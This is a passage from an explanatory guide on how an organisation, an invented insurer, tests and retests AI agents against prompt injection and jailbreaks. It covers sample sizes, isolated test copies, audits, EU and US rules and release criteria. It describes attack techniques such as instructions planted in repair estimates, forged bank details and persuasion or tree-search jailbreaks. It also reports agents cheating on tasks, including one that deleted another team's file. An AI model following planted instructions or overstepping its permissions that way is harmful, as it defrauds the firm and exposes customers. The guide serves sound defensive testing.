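Epic objected that the study left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. The need for that tuning is a reason to test locally. In 2022, Epic began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it, according to the health news site STAT.

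Nobody tried to deceive the model in the Michigan study, and it still performed far below the vendor's figure. The claims agent also faces unfamiliar data, and it has to deal with fraudsters as well. Encouragingly, the study needed only old records, so the insurer could run a similar test on its archive of settled claims.

### A rule for how much testing is due

The amount of testing should depend on the harm at stake and on how closely the vendor's test resembles the deployment. Suppose A attacks arrive in a month, each success costs c, and the organisation will accept an average monthly loss of L. The success rate then has to stay below L / (A × c). Since n independent attempts without a success put the rate below roughly 3/n, the organisation needs about

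n = 3 × A × c / L

clean attempts. The vendor's attempts count towards n only if the vendor tested with similar tools, incoming content, permissions, instructions and filters. Otherwise the deployer has to make the attempts itself or pay someone to make them.

The figures below are invented, like the insurer:

| System | Attacks, and cost of each success | Acceptable average loss | Clean attempts needed |
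|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant | 20 a month, 50 euros | 500 euros a month | 6 |
| Claims agent, payments only | 20 a month, 5,000 euros | 1,000 euros a month | 300 |
| Agent that controls a city's water valves | 1 a year, 50 million euros | 5,000 euros a year | 30,000 |

The drafting assistant is the chat window for wording letters. At worst, a planted instruction can produce a bad draft that a clerk has to notice and rewrite. A vendor's tests of plain chat closely resemble this use, so they can replace the six attempts. The insurer only needs to confirm that the window has no access to files, email or the web.

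The vendor's results don't count towards the 300 attempts on the claims agent's payments. Anthropic's injection tests covered coding, computer use and browsing. Gray Swan's competition included an email assistant, which is closer to the claims agent but had different tools and permissions. These results can help the insurer choose a model. All 300 attempts should target payments, because real attackers may all use whichever attack earns them money.

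The number of attacks is a guess, and any error in it changes n by the same factor. The insurer can often reduce the harm more cheaply than it can run more tests. Halving the limit on each payment also halves the number of test attempts it needs.

The rule gives no number for customer files because there is no sensible way to price a leaked medical history. The insurer should rely on the direct test of the access limit for those files.

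For the water system, nobody could write 30,000 realistic, independent scenarios, so no feasible test can justify letting that agent move the valves by itself. The operator should let the agent recommend settings and use a separate system, which the agent can't change, to refuse unsafe ones. The operator should then hire an outside team to look for ways around that system. A vendor's capability rating is also useful here, because a model that is skilled at hacking is more likely to find a way around it.

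### A minimum test

The insurer should base its scenarios on what the agent's account has permission to do, which may be more than its instructions suggest. The claims agent can make payments, open files, send emails and write notes, and untrusted text reaches it through emails, photographs, repair estimates and medical bills. Text from any of the four sources could lead the agent to misuse any of the four permissions, which gives 16 combinations, and the insurer can check whether the 20 scenarios in its first test covered them all. Those scenarios contained only planted instructions, so it should add some harmless requests, such as the clerk's question about the windscreen, to see whether the agent oversteps.

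The attackers have to adapt. A tester who sees the agent refuse a changed account number should be able to try a letterhead, a different language or a follow-up email from the "garage". An automated attacker can do the same at greater volume. But each adaptive attempt builds on the last, so the attempts aren't independent and the 3/n bound doesn't strictly apply. The insurer can solve this by testing in two stages. Testers first search freely for attacks that work, then keep the wording of the best ones unchanged and run each on fresh estimates from different garages. The first stage shows how long a skilled person needed to find the attacks, and the second gives a usable success rate for them.

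Some tests by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute reached the real world, and this test must not be able to. The insurer's copy of the agent should therefore use a payment tool that only records the payment, a mail server that delivers nothing outside the test, and invented customers, so that the test cannot leak a real medical file.

The copy should match the live system in every other respect. If a technician gives the test account fewer permissions as a precaution, the results will look better than they should.

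The test record should include the attack text, the settings, the versions of the model, instructions, tools and filters, and which model actually answered. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether an update has made the result obsolete.

Someone other than the agent's builder should run the test. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which covers statistical models in banks, uses the term "effective challenge" for criticism by objective experts. They need the expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the organisation to get them fixed. A junior tester who reports to the head of the claims-agent project probably lacks the independence and the standing.

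### Sample sizes

The table gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with a result, at 95% confidence:

| Independent attempts or scenarios | If none succeeds | If one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

Even if all 1,000 attempts in the insurer's test had failed, up to 14% of similar scenarios could still be breakable, because the bound depends on the number of scenarios tested, which was only 20. If one in seven were breakable, a fraudster willing to try several could find one.

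Repeating one scenario is still useful because it reveals attacks that work only occasionally. Thirty tries have a 96% chance of exposing an attack that works one time in ten, but only a 26% chance of exposing one that works one time in a hundred.

With a budget of 600 runs, the insurer could make 30 attempts at each of 20 scenarios or ten at each of 60. If no attack succeeded, the upper bound on the share of breakable scenarios would be 14% under the first plan and about 5% under the second. The second plan would miss more attacks that work only occasionally, since ten tries have only a 65% chance of exposing an attack that works one time in ten. In Anthropic's browser test of Claude Opus 5, in scenarios where any attack succeeded, more than 40% of attempts succeeded on average. If the claims agent behaves similarly, ten tries will usually be enough, and the insurer should spend most of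 its budget on new scenarios. It can then add attempts where a single success would be expensive.

The insurer should fix the number of attempts before it starts. Suppose one of 300 attacks succeeds, and the project team asks for another 200 to bring the bound back down to 1%. Even if all 200 fail, the bound no longer has 95% confidence, because the team would have stopped at 300 if it had liked the result. The money would also be better spent fixing whatever allowed the one attack to succeed.

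### Costs and skills

Running an agent many times is fairly cheap. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports spending about 40,000 dollars on 21,730 runs, or just under two dollars a run. The runs covered nine models and nine benchmarks, with tasks that included coding and customer service. At that price, 1,000 runs of the claims agent would cost about 2,000 dollars, although long documents or a more expensive model could raise the total.

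People cost more than the runs. Suppose a technician spends five days building the isolated copy, at 600 euros a day, and a claims handler spends four days preparing documents, at 40 euros an hour. A security specialist charges 1,200 euros a day for eight days of attacks and three days of analysis. With about 2,000 euros for the runs, the test costs just under 20,000 euros.

Without new controls, the payment attack could cost the insurer 14,000 euros a month if all 20 attackers used it. A test that led to an effective control would then pay for itself in about six weeks. If the attackers spread their efforts evenly, the monthly loss would be 700 euros, and the same test would take more than two years to pay for itself through prevented payment losses alone. The case for testing would then depend mainly on the medical files.

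The specialist is the hardest of the three to find. Attacking an agent takes persistence and some knowledge of how models respond to text, and ordinary security training doesn't necessarily include either. Two free tools can help. Microsoft's PyRIT automates attacks, and Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, runs and scores evaluations. Somebody still has to connect them to the agent and review the recorded successful attacks by hand.

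A common objection is that small organisations can't do any of this. An insurance broker with five employees has no security specialist, and 20,000 euros may be more than the agent saves it in a year. Hiring help can also be difficult. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says few outside organisations can assess the most advanced models rigorously and securely. Firms that test ordinary business applications are easier to find, but they still charge.

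The objection is right about measuring success rates. A small broker can't make 300 independent attempts, and it shouldn't treat ten as a substitute. But the objection is a much weaker reason to test nothing. In an afternoon, the broker can log in with the agent's account and try to open another customer's file and email an unknown address. These checks need no statistics, because an access system either allows an action or blocks it.

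Brokers that use the same product can also ask its maker for one shared test, or commission one through their trade association. A broker that can do none of this should keep the agent away from payments and customer files. The drawback is that small firms will then get less out of agents than large ones.

### Outside evidence

In a report for developers, the Frontier Model Forum describes three functions of outside assessments. The Forum's members are among the companies that outside assessors examine, but a buyer can also use these three functions to judge what an assessment is worth.

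In a confirmation, the assessor checks the vendor's own work, for example by rerunning a test or reviewing whether its conclusions follow from the evidence. Reruns can expose set-up mistakes, like the wrong "thinking" setting in Gray Swan's July tests. But a confirmation relies on the vendor's method, so if the vendor chose weak attackers, even a perfect rerun will confirm a number that is too low.

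In an assessment for robustness, the assessor uses their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards. This kind of assessment is more useful to the insurer because a new attacker can change the result completely, as the stronger version of Shade did with Opus 5's coding scenarios.

In the last type, supplementation, the assessor lends the vendor expertise or extra staff. The Forum acknowledges that this is less about evaluating safety claims, so a buyer who reads that a vendor "worked with outside experts" should ask what the experts did. A small organisation testing its own deployment, however, needs this kind of help.

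Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose something closer to a financial audit. Auditors would get secure access to confidential information, verify the vendor's claims, and examine the whole company as well as its products. The proposal has four levels of assurance. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for all developers of the most advanced models. They suggest the second, which relies less on the company's own statements, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

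The assurance a buyer can get today still depends heavily on what the vendor chooses to tell the auditor. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each finding to come with the assumptions under which it holds. An insurer could ask for those assumptions now, but a finding about one model version with certain filters is useful only if the insurer can see which version and filters it is running. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing, though they also call for stricter rules on auditors' independence.

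Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website launched in December 2026, makes vendors easier to compare. It has 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, and some of that cheating looks like the oversteps that worry the insurer. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

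GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so an agent that always cheated in two of them and never in the rest would score 8%. The difference between the first two models could come from a couple of scenarios that have nothing to do with insurance. The difference between either of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to explain that way, and a buyer can reasonably rule out a model on such a result. Gray Swan has a commercial tie to one of the companies it ranks, because OpenAI has commissioned tests from it.

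Government institutes have no product to sell, but they can't examine every company's agent. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI in the United States concentrate on severe dangers, such as AI helping people with weapons or cyberattacks. The UK institute helped with jailbreak tests of GOV.UK Chat, but that is a government service. A private insurer will usually have to rely on what the institutes publish.

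Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025 was closer to the insurer's situation. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, which tested working applications rather than bare models. The pilot's report advises organisations to work out first which risks matter in their own setting, and not to assume that suitable test data already exists. It also recommends checking the steps inside an application as well as its final answers, and being cautious when a language model judges the results.

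This is the best model for a medium-sized insurer, because the tester supplies the method and the insurer supplies the documents and knows what would count as harm. The work doesn't prove that such tests prevent attacks, because much of it concerned ordinary problems such as accuracy, and the 17 organisations that volunteered probably took testing more seriously than most.

### Legal and supervisory duties

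The EU's AI Act places most testing duties on providers. The provider of a high-risk system must test it before release and make it resilient against people who try to manipulate it. Article 26 gives deployers of such systems other duties. They must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months;
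- suspend its use, and inform the provider and the authorities, if they have reason to think it presents a risk of the kind the Act covers.

The article doesn't require a deployer to attack its own system, but a deployer that has never tried to make its agent fail will struggle to know what its overseers should watch for.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed these duties in July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 26, now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The earlier date was 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI used as a safety component in products covered by other EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* attributes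 the delay to the need to have technical standards and support ready before enforcement begins.

The drafting assistant isn't on the Annex III list. The claims agent probably isn't either, because the entry on private insurance covers only risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The water agent would be high-risk if it served as a safety component in the water supply. An organisation that builds a high-risk system for its own use may also have the provider's duties, including testing.

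The insurer has a clearer duty under another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025. All but the smallest firms it covers must test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. Paying claims is probably such a function. The testers must be independent, though they may be employees. The law doesn't mention planted instructions, but a yearly test that left out the agent's main weakness would be hard to defend.

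In the United States, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) recommends testing a system under conditions similar to those in which it will operate, a test that Epic's model failed in Michigan. This advice applies to deployers as much as to developers.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced the detailed guidance on models that American banks had had since 2011. The new version treats validating vendors' products as an important part of managing model risk, and allows either the bank or an outside party to do it. A bank should understand how the vendor designed the model, monitor whether it remains accurate, and evaluate any changes made to fit the bank's needs. If a bank has to use a model before validation is complete, it should consider limits on its use. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than 30 billion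 dollars in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing rapidly. So the clearest guidance that customers should validate a vendor's model doesn't apply to a system like the claims agent. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in its version, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of such AI.

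In November the same office issued a framework for its examiners that does cover agents. OCC (2026), which calls AI "super intelligence" following a presidential order, suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. The claims agent and the drafting assistant differ in the same way.

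Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that the framework creates no enforceable requirements and sets no supervisory expectations for banks. However, the framework does show what examiners may look at. For example, a bank may document which data and systems an agent can reach and which actions it can take. It may also monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

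State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have taken a similar approach. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. A bank that has never tested its agent may therefore have to explain why to an examiner, even though no rule required the test.

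## Retesting and changing controls after updates

A test result holds for the system that the testers attacked, and few systems stay the same for long. The insurer may edit the claims agent's instructions or give the agent a new tool. The vendor may replace the model or adjust its filters. Attackers can also improve while the system stays the same. In Anthropic's coding test, Gray Swan's stronger attack program raised the attack success rate against Claude Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 56.87%.

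### The same attacks on three models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), by Nicola Franco of AI4I, the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, gives customers a reason to doubt that a newer model will be at least as hard to attack as the one before. Franco tried to jailbreak three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, listed here in order of release. The first version, from June 2026, covered the first two, and Franco added Fable 5.1 some months later.

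The study used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from fraud to child safety. An open model without safety training wrote the attacks, which belonged to four families:

- tree search, in which the attacker writes several versions of a request, drops the hopeless ones and develops the rest;
- iterative refinement, in which it rewrites a single prompt after each refusal;
- persuasion, in which it rewrites the request only once, for example as a compliance team's question about fraud;
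- static disguises, such as ciphers and fixed role-play templates.

A program flagged apparent successes, and five models from five vendors then judged each one. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of the five judged the answer harmful. This removed many false successes. Only 15.5% of the flagged answers that iterative refinement got from Opus 4.8 met the four-vote threshold.

Static disguises almost never worked on the two models that faced them. Only tree search and persuasion ran in full against all three, with 15,652 attempts on each model:

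| Attempts that succeeded | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search, counting only attempts that got a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, counting only attempts that got a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

The newest model was the weakest. Fable 5 scored well partly because it returned nothing to 44% of the prompts, and an empty reply can't be harmful. Among the prompts that got a reply, tree search worked about as often on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8, but the difference in persuasion remains. For criminal and economic requests, the category closest to an insurer's worries about its own staff, persuasion succeeded 0.5% of the time against Fable 5 and 15.7% against Fable 5.1. However, tree search on child-safety requests succeeded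 about half as often after the update as before.

Franco acknowledges a serious flaw in the comparison. The attacking model changed between rounds, from Qwen3-32B to the newer Qwen3.8-27B, so Fable 5.1 may have faced a better attacker. Franco argues that a better attacker should have helped both attacks about equally, whereas successes by persuasion rose 18-fold and successes by tree search less than twofold. This argument isn't conclusive, because persuasion gets only one try and so may depend more on the attacker's skill than a search that can correct itself. Franco defends the direction of the change but not its size. Attacking Fable 5 again with the newer model would settle the matter, but Franco hasn't done that.

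The order of the other two models is also less certain than it appears in the table. Opus 4.8, not Fable 5.1, would have ranked last if one or two judges had been enough to confirm a success. Fable 5 was the most robust under every rule.

Anthropic's own system card also suggests that Fable 5.1 is easier to jailbreak than Fable 5. Without standing instructions, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 94.67% of harmful requests, compared with 96.94% for Fable 5. The company's reviewers also found the new model somewhat easier to sway when a request was made to look legitimate, for example by presenting it as an academic exercise. Both models scored about 99.5% with the instructions used on claude.ai, but the insurer's agent doesn't get those instructions.

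The update improved resistance to indirect prompt injection. In Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 6.5% of the time against Fable 5 and 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, although older models answered some of the requests in both cases. The same update could therefore be good for an insurer whose agent reads strangers' emails but bad for an employer whose staff might jailbreak a chat assistant.

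In other research, *JailMeter* (2026) tried 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that newer models generally resisted better. But *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which updates of GPT, Llama and Qwen did not consistently improve resistance to attack. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) shows that an update can also raise average accuracy on ordinary tasks while breaking cases that used to work, and it found no single sign that predicts which ones. So the insurer can't tell from a version number or a better average whether its own agent has become safer.

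### Changes under one model name

A vendor can also change a service without changing the model's name. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it said it would refine the model's filters after launch. Two days later, after what Willison calls a huge outcry, it made visible its hidden limits on help with AI development. It also revised the model's system card that day, so customers who rely on system cards should save dated copies.

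On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government export-control order that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would disable both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

Fable 5 came back on 1 July with the stricter filter, which Anthropic says blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases.

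If the claims agent had run on Fable 5, it would have been out of service for 12 working days, in which about 5,700 emails arrive. The insurer could have switched to Opus 4.8 that weekend, but the insurer's tests of Fable 5 wouldn't have applied to the new model. Without filters, Opus 4.8 had been far easier to attack than Opus 5 in Anthropic's browser test. A deployer therefore needs a substitute model that it has already tested.

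The next change would have been easier to overlook. At launch, Fable 5's filter blocked almost all biology requests and passed them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced on 7 August that a narrower filter had cut the number of biology requests passed on by about 85%, and that those still passed on now went to Opus 5. The change affected everyday health questions, such as what a lab result means. If medical bills also set off the old filter, as they might well have, a July test with instructions planted in medical bills would have measured Opus 4.8, but from August Fable 5 would have read most of the same bills itself.

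The insurer can notice this only if it records which model answered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes testers who saw Fable 5 switch to Opus 4.8 mid-task. The switch appeared in a separate log event rather than in the response, so software that saved only the responses would have missed it.

### What should trigger a retest

The insurer should specify an exact model version in its software, so that a new version goes live only when the insurer decides. The vendor's filters can still change, and so can everything on the insurer's side.

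| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A new model version, or a new substitute for flagged requests | Everything |
| A change in the vendor's filters | Recorded attacks and ordinary claims that the filter might affect, such as those with medical bills |
| Edited instructions | Recorded attacks and the tests for oversteps |
| A new tool, permission or source of documents | The access checks, plus new scenarios that use the addition |
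| A newly published attack method, or a real attack that got through | Fresh attacks on the permissions it could exploit |
| Three months without any of these | Recorded attacks and a day of fresh ones |

The last row is there because the insurer may not hear of every change. A cheap nightly check can catch some of them sooner. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of drift between two versions of a system, t and t+1:

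D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t chooses for request x, such as answering, refusing or passing the case to a person. D is the probability that the two versions choose different types of outcome for the same request. The insurer could run 200 old emails through a copy of the agent every night and count how many outcomes differ from the night before.

Some of the 200 will differ even when nothing has changed. If about six usually differ and 20 do one morning, somebody should read those 20 to see whether the change is for the better. The nightly check should also compare amounts, because the measure misses an agent that pays the right garage the wrong amount.

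### Comparing the new result with the old one

A retest needs to repeat the fixed set of recorded attacks to check whether an old weakness has returned. It also needs new attacks by testers who adapt to the new version, because a vendor may have trained the model against the recorded ones.

The recorded attacks are biased in favour of any new version because they were included for having once worked on the old one. Some worked by luck, and the old version would also resist some of them on a second try. The insurer should therefore run both sets on both versions in the same week, with the same attackers and scoring. This also avoids the flaw in the AI4I comparison. Running both versions is usually possible because Anthropic promises in *Model deprecations* to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and lists Fable 5 as available until at least June 2027.

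Chance can still produce a difference between the two results, so a retest of 50 attempts detects only large changes. In the insurer's first test, the forged change of bank details worked in seven of 50 attempts. If it worked in three of 50 on the new version, that would be weak evidence of improvement, because two equally robust versions would differ by at least this much in about a third of such comparisons. At the usual 5% level, only a fall to zero would be clear evidence of improvement, and only a rise to 17 or more would be clear evidence of decline.

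### A rule that blocks release

The insurer should write its release rule before it sees the results, because by the time they arrive the project team will want the new version. A rule of "no worse than last time" would work badly, because a version exactly as robust as the old one, with a true rate of 14%, would do worse than seven in 50, and so fail the rule, about 40% of the time.

It is better to set limits on harm. The new version stays out of service if:

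- any attack sends out another customer's file, or an access check opens one;
- the expected loss from forged bank details could exceed 3,000 euros a month;
- a fresh attack causes a kind of harm that no existing control covers;
- the agent fails more than 2% of the ordinary claims that the old version completed.

For the second limit, the insurer uses the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. It again assumes 20 attacks a month, payments of 5,000 euros, and clerks who catch nine in ten of the forged accounts that the agent passes on as genuine. With eight successes in 50 attempts, the upper end is 29% and the possible monthly loss is 2,900 euros, so the version passes. With nine, the figures are 31% and 3,100 euros, so it fails. An equally robust version would still fail about a quarter of the time. If that is too often, the insurer can plan more attempts, but only before the test begins.

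Only the person who accepts the residual risk should be able to override the rule, and any override should be in writing and have an end date. An override can be justified, for example, if the vendor is about to retire the old version.

### A way back

A new version can pass every test and still fail on real claims, so the insurer should start it on a small share of them and keep the old one ready. Keeping the old version ready means saving its instructions, tool definitions and filter settings as well as the model's name. The insurer may also have to restore the earlier connecting software. For example, Anthropic's October 2026 interface rejects requests that set "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are, so an older set-up that relies on it needs the older interface.

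Rolling back to an earlier model version doesn't restore the vendor's old filters, and after an event like the suspension in June there may be no earlier version available. The insurer should practise switching to its substitute model once, and know how many emails its clerks can handle if both models fail.

### When to loosen a control

Tightening a control needs little evidence, because a needless restriction costs some hours of clerks' time and the insurer can lift it again. Loosening one needs more. The insurer should be able to show that:

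- another control now prevents or limits the same harm;
- testers have attacked the wider permission itself, on the version now in use;
- staff notice failures in drills while they can still undo them;
- somebody can restore the old limit within minutes.

These conditions don't apply to the limit on customer files. The insurer set that limit assuming an attack will succeed, so a lower success rate is no reason to relax it.

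Anthropic's change to its biology filter is a fair example of the process. The company started with a very broad filter, rewrote the rules with expert advice, retrained the filter, and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests. The new filter still blocked work that could serve both medicine and weapons, such as virology. The announcement gives a figure for the reduction in interruptions, but not for the harmful requests that the new filter misses. A deployer that loosens a control should measure both.

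A manager who wants to relax a control will most likely argue that nothing has gone wrong for months. This is weak evidence. Perhaps nobody attacked, or an attack succeeded and nobody noticed, as with the gap in Anthropic's weapons filters that lasted eleven months. The control may also have prevented incidents by making fraud unprofitable.

Even when none of this applies, a few months without a wrong payment prove little. If wrong payments occur at random and none occurs in six months, the true rate could still be one every two months. A count of failed attacks is more informative. If the insurer recognised 60 planted instructions in that time and none led to a payment, the success rate of such attacks is probably below 5%, though the attacks it didn't recognise may have been more effective.

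### Raising the payment cap

Suppose the claims department wants to raise the agent's cap from 5,000 to 10,000 euros per payment. Clerks now make 80 payments a month in that range by hand, and each takes 15 minutes. The higher cap would save 20 hours, or 800 euros, a month, but one wrong payment of 10,000 euros would cancel more than a year of savings.

The department points to six months without a wrong payment. The change breaks even if wrong payments happen once every 12.5 months. To show from its record alone that they happen less often than that, the department would need more than three years without one. The whole record would also have to come from one system, but Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026.

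Testing is faster but takes many attempts. The rule from the previous section required 300 clean attempts at the old cap, given 20 attacks a month and an acceptable loss of 1,000 euros. Doubling the cap raises that to 600, and larger payments may attract more fraudsters, which would raise it further.

A narrower change needs much less evidence. The insurer could raise the cap only for accounts that have been in its register, unchanged, for at least a year, and only up to the amount a clerk has approved for the claim. An account entered through a forged change of bank details then couldn't receive these larger payments for a year, and a planted instruction couldn't raise one above the approved amount. Ordinary payment software enforces both conditions, so a technician can test them by trying to pay 9,000 euros to a new account, and 9,000 euros on a claim approved for 6,000. A clerk can still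 approve the wrong amount, but that was already true when clerks made these payments by hand.

The insurer should agree to this version and refuse the general increase. It can start with a cap of 7,500 euros, keep the one-day hold, and run a drill to see whether clerks cancel a planted payment in time. The cap should return to 5,000 euros automatically after a failed drill or a wrong payment, and whenever a new model version goes live, until the retest is complete.
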